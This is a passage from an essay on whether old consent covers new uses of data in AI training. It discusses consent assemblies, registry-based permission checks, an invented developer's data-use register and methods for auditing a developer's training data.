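Sheehan defends broad consent on the grounds that people can agree to a system of oversight without knowing which studies will be done. This is also a good answer to the scope problem. An EDPB factsheet (2026) gives the example of a hospital network that asks patients for broad consent to research in a range of medical disciplines. To make up for the vagueness of the consent, researchers must follow strict terms of use, an ethics committee independently reviews every future project, and the consent expires after five years. According to the EDPB's full guidelines, one such consent may cover different projects run by several organisations.

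Consent to oversight can work for models, but it covers only the uses that the committee can see and refuse. If the hospitals train a model to detect lung cancer and want to adapt it to breast cancer, the committee can review the change. If they publish the weights, the committee will probably never hear of later adaptations. If they let doctors ask the model anything, the committee can approve only a category of questions.

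### One record among billions

Another reply is that one person's data hardly affect a large model. A 200-token forum post is one part in 50 billion of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Unless the model has memorised the post, removing it would make no noticeable difference to users. It is hard to see how the writer has an interest in every later use of the model.

A single volunteer has almost no effect on a study of 500,000 people, but UK Biobank still asked each of them for consent. If having little effect on a model were a reason not to ask one contributor, it would be a reason not to ask any of them. The developer could then take the whole collection without permission, even though the model could not exist without that data.

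The reply is partly right, because it is a stretch to say that a chatbot uses the woman's post about diabetes whenever it suggests a recipe, and she has little reason to want a say over the recipe. Consent matters more when a model reproduces someone's words, imitates them, or learns from few people. If a company fine-tunes a voice model on equal amounts of speech from ten actors, each supplies a tenth of the data.

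### Public benefit without consent

Some uses of data do not need consent. A health service may need complete records to track an epidemic, and the European permit system does not require consent for a much wider range of research. Consent also plays little part in web scraping, and the EDPB's draft effectively rules it out in favour of legitimate interests, according to *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

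India's data protection law gives companies less freedom. It allows use without consent only for listed purposes, such as medical emergencies and epidemics, and has no general exception for legitimate interests. A company that wants to train AI on customers' data beyond what they agreed to must ask again, anonymise the data or give up the plan, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

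Public benefit can justify training some models without consent, but it does not extend consent that people gave earlier. An organisation that relies on public benefit should not tell people that they agreed. It also has to name the benefit and show that it needs the data, which is about as hard for a general model as listing its purposes. The pandemic justified collecting GP records for Covid research, so promises about Foresight that went beyond Covid drew objections.

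Who benefits also matters. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a healthcare AI system trained on records from public hospitals in poorer areas and then used in private hospitals for richer patients. The poorer patients would bear the privacy risk while the richer patients got the better care, which is a weak case for overriding the poorer patients' wishes.

### A later use that passes

Old consent sometimes covers a new model. Suppose a university trains a model on UK Biobank's heart scans to predict heart failure, and later wants to adapt it to predict strokes. The volunteers agreed to long-term use of their information for health-related research, which clearly includes predicting strokes. UK Biobank approves the change, the model stays with the approved team, and the team publishes its findings without revealing anything about an individual.

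A volunteer in 2007 could not have foreseen the method, but she agreed to a purpose and a set of rules, and both still apply. Few volunteers would be surprised by the study. If the university then licensed the model to an insurer for setting premiums, the consent would not cover that use, because setting premiums is not health research.

### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose that a randomly selected group, called a consent assembly, should decide for everyone affected. They model it on the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used for questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and choose 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population.

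A data protection authority could run the consent assembly. Members would hear from the company and from independent experts, then debate. They could accept the use, refuse it or set conditions, such as a time limit. The assembly would submit a recommendation only if at least 75% of members agreed, and a new group would reconsider it when the technology or the law changed.

Kyi and colleagues describe an invented case in which a start-up offers to pay online platforms for photos whose owners once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". The platforms cannot trace everyone, so they ask for an assembly. It includes people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in other people's photos. The authority that convenes it also holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people because of how AI systems have affected them. The assembly refuses because users could not have known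 about generative AI when they agreed. The start-up may ask again about photos that people uploaded after they knew about it.

The case is invented, so the refusal is not evidence of how a real assembly would decide. A small panel's views can also differ from the public's by chance. If 70% of the population would agree to a use, the chance that at least 75% of a randomly drawn panel would agree is about one in six for a panel of 100 and more than one in four for a panel of 30. Balanced selection would reduce these chances somewhat, and debate may change members' minds in either direction.

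Assemblies are most useful where a model affects third parties, because no single user can speak for the other people in a photo. They are less suited to general models, because Kyi and colleagues want each assembly to consider one purpose, such as measuring the effect of advertisements, and a general model has no single purpose.

They acknowledge that individuals would lose some autonomy, that the system would take time to set up and that companies might try to influence members. People could opt out of the collective decision. A group's decision may also fail the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific, so they suggest that assemblies could instead set defaults for individuals to accept or change. This version is better because an assembly may have good authority to set a default, whereas calling its decision "consent" hides the fact that some people would have refused.

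### Checking permission when someone uses the model

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that consent to training is all or nothing. An artist who agrees has no direct control over how, where or for how long people use the model, while one who refuses misses out on uses she would have welcomed. The researchers would leave the decision with individuals but check it each time somebody uses the model.

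The design includes a registry where artists record what they allow and for how long. Any artist or work missing from the registry is off limits. When a user types a request, one program identifies the people and works named in it, and another looks up their conditions. The model produces the output only if the request meets all the conditions. The system logs each use so that the artist can be paid. Artists can change or withdraw their permission.

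Suppose a user asks a system for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. In this example, which draws on a real pilot scheme, Grimes lets people use her voice with their own original material but not to transform someone else's song. The system therefore refuses and helps the user change the request. The request would have failed even with Grimes's permission, because the song is not in the registry.

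This would suit the voice actor, who could allow audiobooks and nothing else, but it would do little for patients, because the check starts from a name in the request. A person who asks a chatbot about diabetes medicine does not name the woman whose post helped to train it. Hutiri and colleagues see the same gap in requests that refer to a whole musical genre. They also leave open who would run the registry, how to resolve conflicts between several owners of one song, and how accurately software can check requests. Anyone running published weights could also leave the check out.

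A health custodian could check the purpose of each request instead of looking for names. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers could ask users to state their purpose and refuse requests for purposes the patients hadn't consented to. Users could lie, but the hospital would have a log of the stated purposes to audit. The hospital would also avoid creating a registry of patients, which would itself be sensitive.

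### A test for an old consent

An old consent covers a new use of a model only if the answer to all seven of these questions is yes:

1. Did the person agree, and does the organisation know what she was told? The explanation counts as well as the form.
2. Does every use that the organisation will allow fall within the purpose she agreed to? For a general model, this means all its uses and not just the first.
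3. Would she reasonably have expected this use? Nogel would require a fresh review when a project enters a new research area, adds a new source of data, changes the model's main purpose or starts using it in patients' care.
4. Did she accept that people like those who will hold the model might receive her data, and must they keep to the limits she was promised?
5. Can the promised overseers still see this use and stop it?
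6. Is the consent still in force, with no expiry or withdrawal?
7. Can the organisation avoid revealing anything about her that she did not agree to reveal? If the use reveals something about another identifiable person, it needs a separate justification.

If the answer is no, the organisation must ask for consent again, find another justification or drop the use. European law sometimes allows reuse for a compatible purpose, which *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) describes as a balancing test with five criteria. Under the GDPR, these are the link between the purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people and the safeguards. A new use can pass this test without anyone having consented to it.

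| New use | Does the old consent cover it? | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| A university adapts its UK Biobank heart model to strokes, with approval | Yes | None fails |
| The same university publishes a general medical model trained on participants' records | No | 2, 4 and 5 |
| A company uses the audiobook actor's voice in a political advertisement | No | 2 |
| A hospital starts using a research model to guide treatment | Not without a fresh review | 3 |
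| A developer trains a chatbot on the woman's forum post | There is no consent to apply | 1 |

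## A data-use register for an AI developer, worked through

To tell whether an old consent covers a new use, an organisation needs to know what people agreed to and what it now plans to do. A register could record both. The developer in the example below, Tarn, is invented, as are its data and contracts.

Tarn runs an app that answers patients' health questions and summarises records for doctors. It wants to train a new model, Tarn 1, on notes about hospital patients who gave consent, a licensed news archive, and chats from the app's users.

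### Entries for sources and uses

A British health register normally has one entry for each approved agreement or project. Because a model can draw on many sources and the same source can be used for many models, Tarn keeps one set of entries for its sources and another for its uses of them.

| Source field | Hospital notes | News archive | Users' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | One hospital, 40,000 patients, names replaced by codes | One publisher, 2 million articles | Tarn's app, 300,000 users |
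| Permission | Signed consent to "software that supports patients' care", including by companies | Licence to train and run Tarn's models for any lawful business | A setting that users switch on to "improve Tarn's health assistant" |
| Limits | No insurance or advertising, and the hospital's access committee reviews each new use | Tarn may not give the weights to anyone else | No sharing outside Tarn |
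| Expiry | End of 2030 | End of 2028 | When the user switches the setting off |
| Withdrawals | 60 patients, out of new training within 30 days and out of models in use by the next January | 400 articles, out of new training only | 9,000 users, on the same terms as the patients |

The public sees only the number of withdrawals, not the names. The permissions do not cover other people described in the notes, articles and chats, so each entry must also state Tarn's legal basis for using their data.

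The entry for chats should mention any court order to keep them, because deleting a chat may not remove every copy. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes how a New York court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs for a copyright case. Nobody asked the users about using their chats in the case. The judge later made the company hand over 20 million de-identified chats and found the existing privacy protections adequate, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she added 88 million output logs in March 2026.

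An entry for a use names the model, the training stage, the purpose, the form of release, any successor models and the reviewers. Tarn plans four uses:

| Use field | Pretraining | Fine-tuning for an insurer | Public release | Training a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tarn 1 | Tarn 1 Cover | Tarn 1 | Tarn 2 |
| Training stage | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | None | Pretraining on text that Tarn 1 wrote |
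| Purpose | Health assistant for patients and doctors | Recommending premiums from applicants' medical reports | Anything | Next version of the health assistant |
| Release | Service on Tarn's computers | Service for one insurer | Weights that anyone can download | Service on Tarn's computers |
| Successor models | Tarn 1 Cover and Tarn 2 | None planned | Unknown, because anyone could build one | None planned |

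The hospital's committee reviews every use of its notes, and the publisher reviews every use of its archive. No outside organisation holds the chats, so a panel of app users reviews every use of them to keep Tarn from judging its own plans.

### Twelve verdicts

As with pooled genetic datasets, a use can go ahead only if it passes for every source, including those that reached the model through an earlier one:

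sources(new model) = sources(parent model) ∪ new data

If another model wrote the new data, that model's sources count too.

| Event | Hospital notes | News archive | Users' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Tarn 1 | Yes, if the committee approves | Yes | Yes, for users who switched the setting on |
| Fine-tuning for the insurer | No | Yes | No |
| Public release of the weights | No | No | Not without asking users again |
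| Training Tarn 2 on Tarn 1's outputs | Yes, after the January retraining and with approval | Ask the publisher | Yes, after the January retraining |

The hospital notes pass the first event only because Tarn entered a narrow purpose. "General-purpose assistant" would have failed, since patients agreed only to software that supports care. The finished product must also match the stated purpose, so Tarn has to make its assistant decline requests unrelated to health.

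The notes and chats both shaped the weights that Tarn 1 Cover would start from. Tarn could argue that this event does not touch the notes or chats, because the insurer would supply its own examples for fine-tuning, but a patient who ruled out insurance has no reason to care at which stage her notes were used. A version that only explained to customers what their policy covers would be a closer case, because patients may have been worried only about premiums. The committee should ask them. UK Biobank caused a dispute by reading its own promise about insurers narrowly. Tarn could still serve the insurer with a separate model trained without the notes and chats, at extra cost.

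Users could agree to a public release, but Tarn should ask them before pretraining. If it asked afterwards and only 90,000 agreed, everyone else's chats would already have shaped Tarn 1, and Tarn would have to train another model without those chats and release that one instead. The clinical notes rule out a public release more firmly, because the hospital's committee could not review what strangers did with the weights, and language models trained on clinical notes can reproduce those notes.

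Tarn 2 has the same purpose as Tarn 1, so the notes and chats pass in principle. But some people have withdrawn, and Tarn promised to stop using models trained on their data by January. If Tarn 1 writes training text for Tarn 2 in November, some of the influence of their data could carry over to Tarn 2 and remain after the deadline. Tarn should first retrain Tarn 1 without their data, then generate the text.

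The publisher's licence does not mention outputs. Writing text is arguably part of "running" the model, which the licence allows. But if outputs never counted as use of the archive, Tarn could let the licence lapse in 2028, train each new model on text from the previous one, and keep much of the archive's benefit without paying.

The drawback of counting outputs is that the chain of inherited conditions never ends. If Tarn 1 writes 10,000 arithmetic exercises for some later model, that model inherits the hospital's conditions, though no patient has any stake in the exercises. A reviewer should be able to end the chain in such cases and record the reason. Text about symptoms and treatments should still inherit the conditions.

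### Existing formats for provenance records

Tarn would not have to invent most of the source fields. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, documents in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why and how they made it. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a machine-readable format that MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, now maintains. The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit group of large companies, developed standards for business data.

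| Register field | Datasheets | Croissant 1.1 | Data & Trust Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Answers in prose | Creator, date and links to earlier datasets | Source and lineage |
| Permission and limits | Answers in prose | Licence required, conditions of use optional | Legal rights, intended use and restrictions |
| Withdrawals | Asks whether people can revoke consent | None required | Not among its eight areas |
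| Models trained on the data | Asks about uses so far | None required | Not among its eight areas |
| Who uses it | Researchers who publish datasets | Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML | IBM has tested it |

Croissant is the most widely used. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, though it does not report how many include conditions of use. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, can include DUO codes and more detailed rules. It also recommends a checksum for each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

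A developer's software can ignore the conditions, although MLCommons describes the new version of Croissant as an "active enforcer" of data governance. People can also enter the wrong code. In MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the text of one example describes a dataset open to general research, but the code below it allows only health research.

The Data & Trust Alliance standards are less mature. Their eight areas also include privacy, data type and how recent the data are (Bobbit, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). OASIS, a standards body, has taken over the standards. It published a draft on 7 May 2026 and took comments until 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

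IBM, which helped to write the standards, tested them against its own requirements for pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and synthetic data. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports faster reviews of new datasets but gives no figures, and IBM had changed other processes at the same time. Two of IBM's recommendations would improve Tarn's register. The first is to make the intended use a compulsory field. The second is to have companies name the tool they used to protect privacy instead of stating whether data are anonymised, because people need legal knowledge to judge anonymisation correctly. The Roehampton entry in the NHS register illustrates this difficulty, as it called the same data both "anonymised" and "identifiable".

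Tarn could record individual permissions and withdrawals using a standard for consent records and receipts. W3C's *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* sets out a version that software can read. ISO (2026) published a provenance standard for biological material and data in June, but it excludes data used for diagnosis and treatment, so it may not cover hospital notes.

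All these formats mainly describe datasets, usually before anyone knows which models will be trained on them. The closest match for Tarn's use entries comes from software security. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that record the dataset versions, code, settings and dates of a training run. Each statement includes a hash calculated from the finished model file, so nobody can attach it to a different model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a similar signed list during training, so far only for models that work with tables or images. Tarn would have to add the purpose and the reviewers' verdicts.

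### Web data where nobody can be asked

Suppose Tarn adds a fourth source, pages copied from the web. Tarn cannot fill in the permission field for the people who wrote the pages or appear in them. The entry should state that nobody asked these people for permission, and give Tarn's legal basis, each site's terms on the day Tarn copied it, and a way to object.

Tarn could easily list the sites. A file of ten million domain names and dates, at 100 bytes a line, would take up one gigabyte. The woman who wrote about her diabetes medicine could search it for her forum. To find out whether Tarn kept her post, she would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a tool that checks whether the training data contain a given piece of text. They note that this works best for long, distinctive passages. Tarn should not offer the public such a tool for the hospital notes, because a match could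 confirm that somebody was a patient there.

Notice of this kind is not consent, and most people would never look at it. A collective body could speak for them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would control a large collection of web data and license it to developers. The trust could refuse a use, such as setting insurance premiums, without having to trace every author. Like a consent assembly, it could not rightly claim that each author had agreed, and it would have to make sure that developers did not also train on their own copies of the web.

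### Who would check the entries

An auditor has to compare Tarn's entries with the consent forms, the contracts and the training runs. To check consent, the auditor could pick 100 patient codes at random from the training files and ask the hospital for the signed forms. If 3% of patients had no valid consent, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Questioning the model could not replace this check because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model's answers cannot reveal whether people consented.

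Training runs are harder to check. Tarn could publish a code calculated from each dataset before training, so that any later swap of the files could be detected. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger built on such codes, but the ledger shows only that nobody has altered the records, not that the training happened as recorded.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a stronger check:

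1. The developer fixes the order of the data and the random starting weights in a way that the auditor can verify.
2. It gives the auditor the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training.
3. The auditor repeats a few stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.
4. For the other stretches, the auditor tests whether the model suddenly became better at predicting the data it had supposedly just seen. This effect is strongest immediately after training on a passage and then fades.

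Choi and colleagues' checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for the original run. They caught every attack that other researchers had published against an earlier method, proof-of-learning. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that cheats could fool that method with less computing than honest training takes. Choi and colleagues do not claim that their own checks are secure against every new attack.

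The checks are least likely to catch small changes. Choi and colleagues accept that an affordable check will almost certainly miss a few altered records, so such a check could not prove that Tarn had removed 60 patients. Suppose Tarn saves its training run in 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If Tarn secretly used other data in 100 stretches, the auditor has an 88% chance of picking at least one of those. If it did so in only ten, the chance falls to 18%. Under *OVIG* (2026), auditors make the random selection only after the developer has committed to its records, so the developer can't correct only the stretches they will repeat.

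*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out two further gaps. Choi and colleagues' method does not fit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the data does not exist before training begins. It was also still an open problem how to prove that a developer had *not* used a particular dataset.

Checking the runs Tarn declares will not reveal a run it never mentioned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of audit for AI companies' safety and security claims, and these levels could also apply to a register. At the first level, auditors mostly trust the company's account, and the audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they gather direct evidence over several months, for $1 million or more. This catches carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, but not hidden runs. At the third, they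 track the company's use of computing power to find large undisclosed runs, which could cost several million dollars a year. The paper describes the third level as very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible.

The second level seems the right target for Tarn. If the hospital keeps the notes in its own secure data environment, its logs will record each time Tarn's software reads them. The hospital could then check the register against those logs without relying on Tarn, which nobody could do for the web data.

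### Trade secrets and security

Training data can be a trade secret, and so can the mere fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability, as Lawfare explains. A purpose published before training might give that away. Other details, such as which patient codes went into a run, could harm patients. Tarn should therefore show different readers different parts of the register:

| Reader | What they can see |
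|---|---|
| Public | The sources, permissions, purposes, reviewers, verdicts and dates |
| Companies that build on the model | Also the limits they inherit and the date the model will retire |
| The hospital and the publisher | Also every use of their own data, with withdrawals |
| Auditors and regulators | Also the data mixture, contracts, training logs and sampled consent forms |

According to Margoni and King's *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026), the Act already separates disclosure to regulators, to companies that build on a model, and to the public. They argue that an independent authority should decide what counts as secret and that the developer should have to prove its claim of secrecy. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the EU's highest court rejected blanket claims of secrecy against a person's right of access to data. That case was about the GDPR,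 so they apply it to the AI Act by analogy.

In practice, the rules may favour companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that under the Act's confidentiality article, a company can often block access merely by asserting secrecy, while regulators must show that disclosure is strictly necessary. Margoni and King's rule would suit a register better, because without it Tarn could leave any awkward field blank by claiming secrecy. They also think trade secret law suits specific know-how better than a huge collection of public material. Tarn would therefore have a good case for withholding its data mixture but a weak one for withholding a list of websites.

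The UK Health Data Research Alliance's exception for confidential entries could cover the news archive if the publisher wanted to keep the deal private for a while. Tarn should not delay entries for the notes or chats, because patients and users need to see those entries before training starts.

Auditors could examine the confidential parts on Tarn's premises or in an isolated computer system, under contracts that penalise leaks. If Tarn refused access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* would have the auditors draw unfavourable conclusions. The public register could then mark the entry "not verified".

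Cryptography may eventually let auditors check a developer's register while seeing less of the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on one produced the other. An auditor can then learn, for instance, how many records came from the hospital, with proof that the count is correct, without seeing the notes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) treats such proofs as a complement to provenance records. The records can establish which datasets a developer was allowed to use, and the proofs can establish which data it did use. Proofs of training are still at the research stage, so Tarn's auditors would need to see the data for now.

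### What must trigger a new entry

Tarn cannot list every future use of its model, but it can list the changes that require a new entry:

1. A training run uses a source, even if an earlier run used it too.
2. Tarn offers a model for a purpose, or to a kind of customer, that the current entry does not cover.
3. Another organisation will hold the weights, or Tarn will publish them.
4. Tarn builds a new model from an old one's weights or outputs.
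5. A permission changes or expires, or a deadline for honouring withdrawals arrives.
6. Somebody finds that a model can reveal or infer something about people in the data that the reviewers had not considered.
7. A court order, a leak or a misuse takes the data or weights outside the approved uses.

Tarn can foresee the first four triggers and should publish those entries at least 30 days ahead, so that people have time to object. It can publish entries for the last two only after the discovery. Under the first trigger, Foresight would have needed its own entry before training began, even though an umbrella agreement covered the project.

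These triggers could produce more entries than reviewers can handle. The January retraining uses the same sources for the same purpose, so software could write that entry and check that the withdrawn records are gone. People need to review an entry only when the purpose, the holder of the weights, the permission or the known risk changes. The sixth trigger will cause the most argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports a similar problem with safety certificates, where there is no agreement on how much a model's abilities should have to change before it needs a new one.

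The register cannot have an entry for every question people ask the assistant, so Tarn's entry covers health questions as a category. The user panel could examine a random sample of 1,000 requests every quarter. If 20 of them came from employers screening job applicants, those employers would be using the model for a purpose nobody had approved, and Tarn would have to block that use or submit it for review. Reading the sample is itself a use of the chats, so it needs an entry too.

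Tarn also needs a reason to act on the triggers. Its contracts with the hospital and the publisher could make approval lapse if a trigger occurs and Tarn makes no entry in the register. Tarn would then have to take the model out of service until the reviewers had decided.
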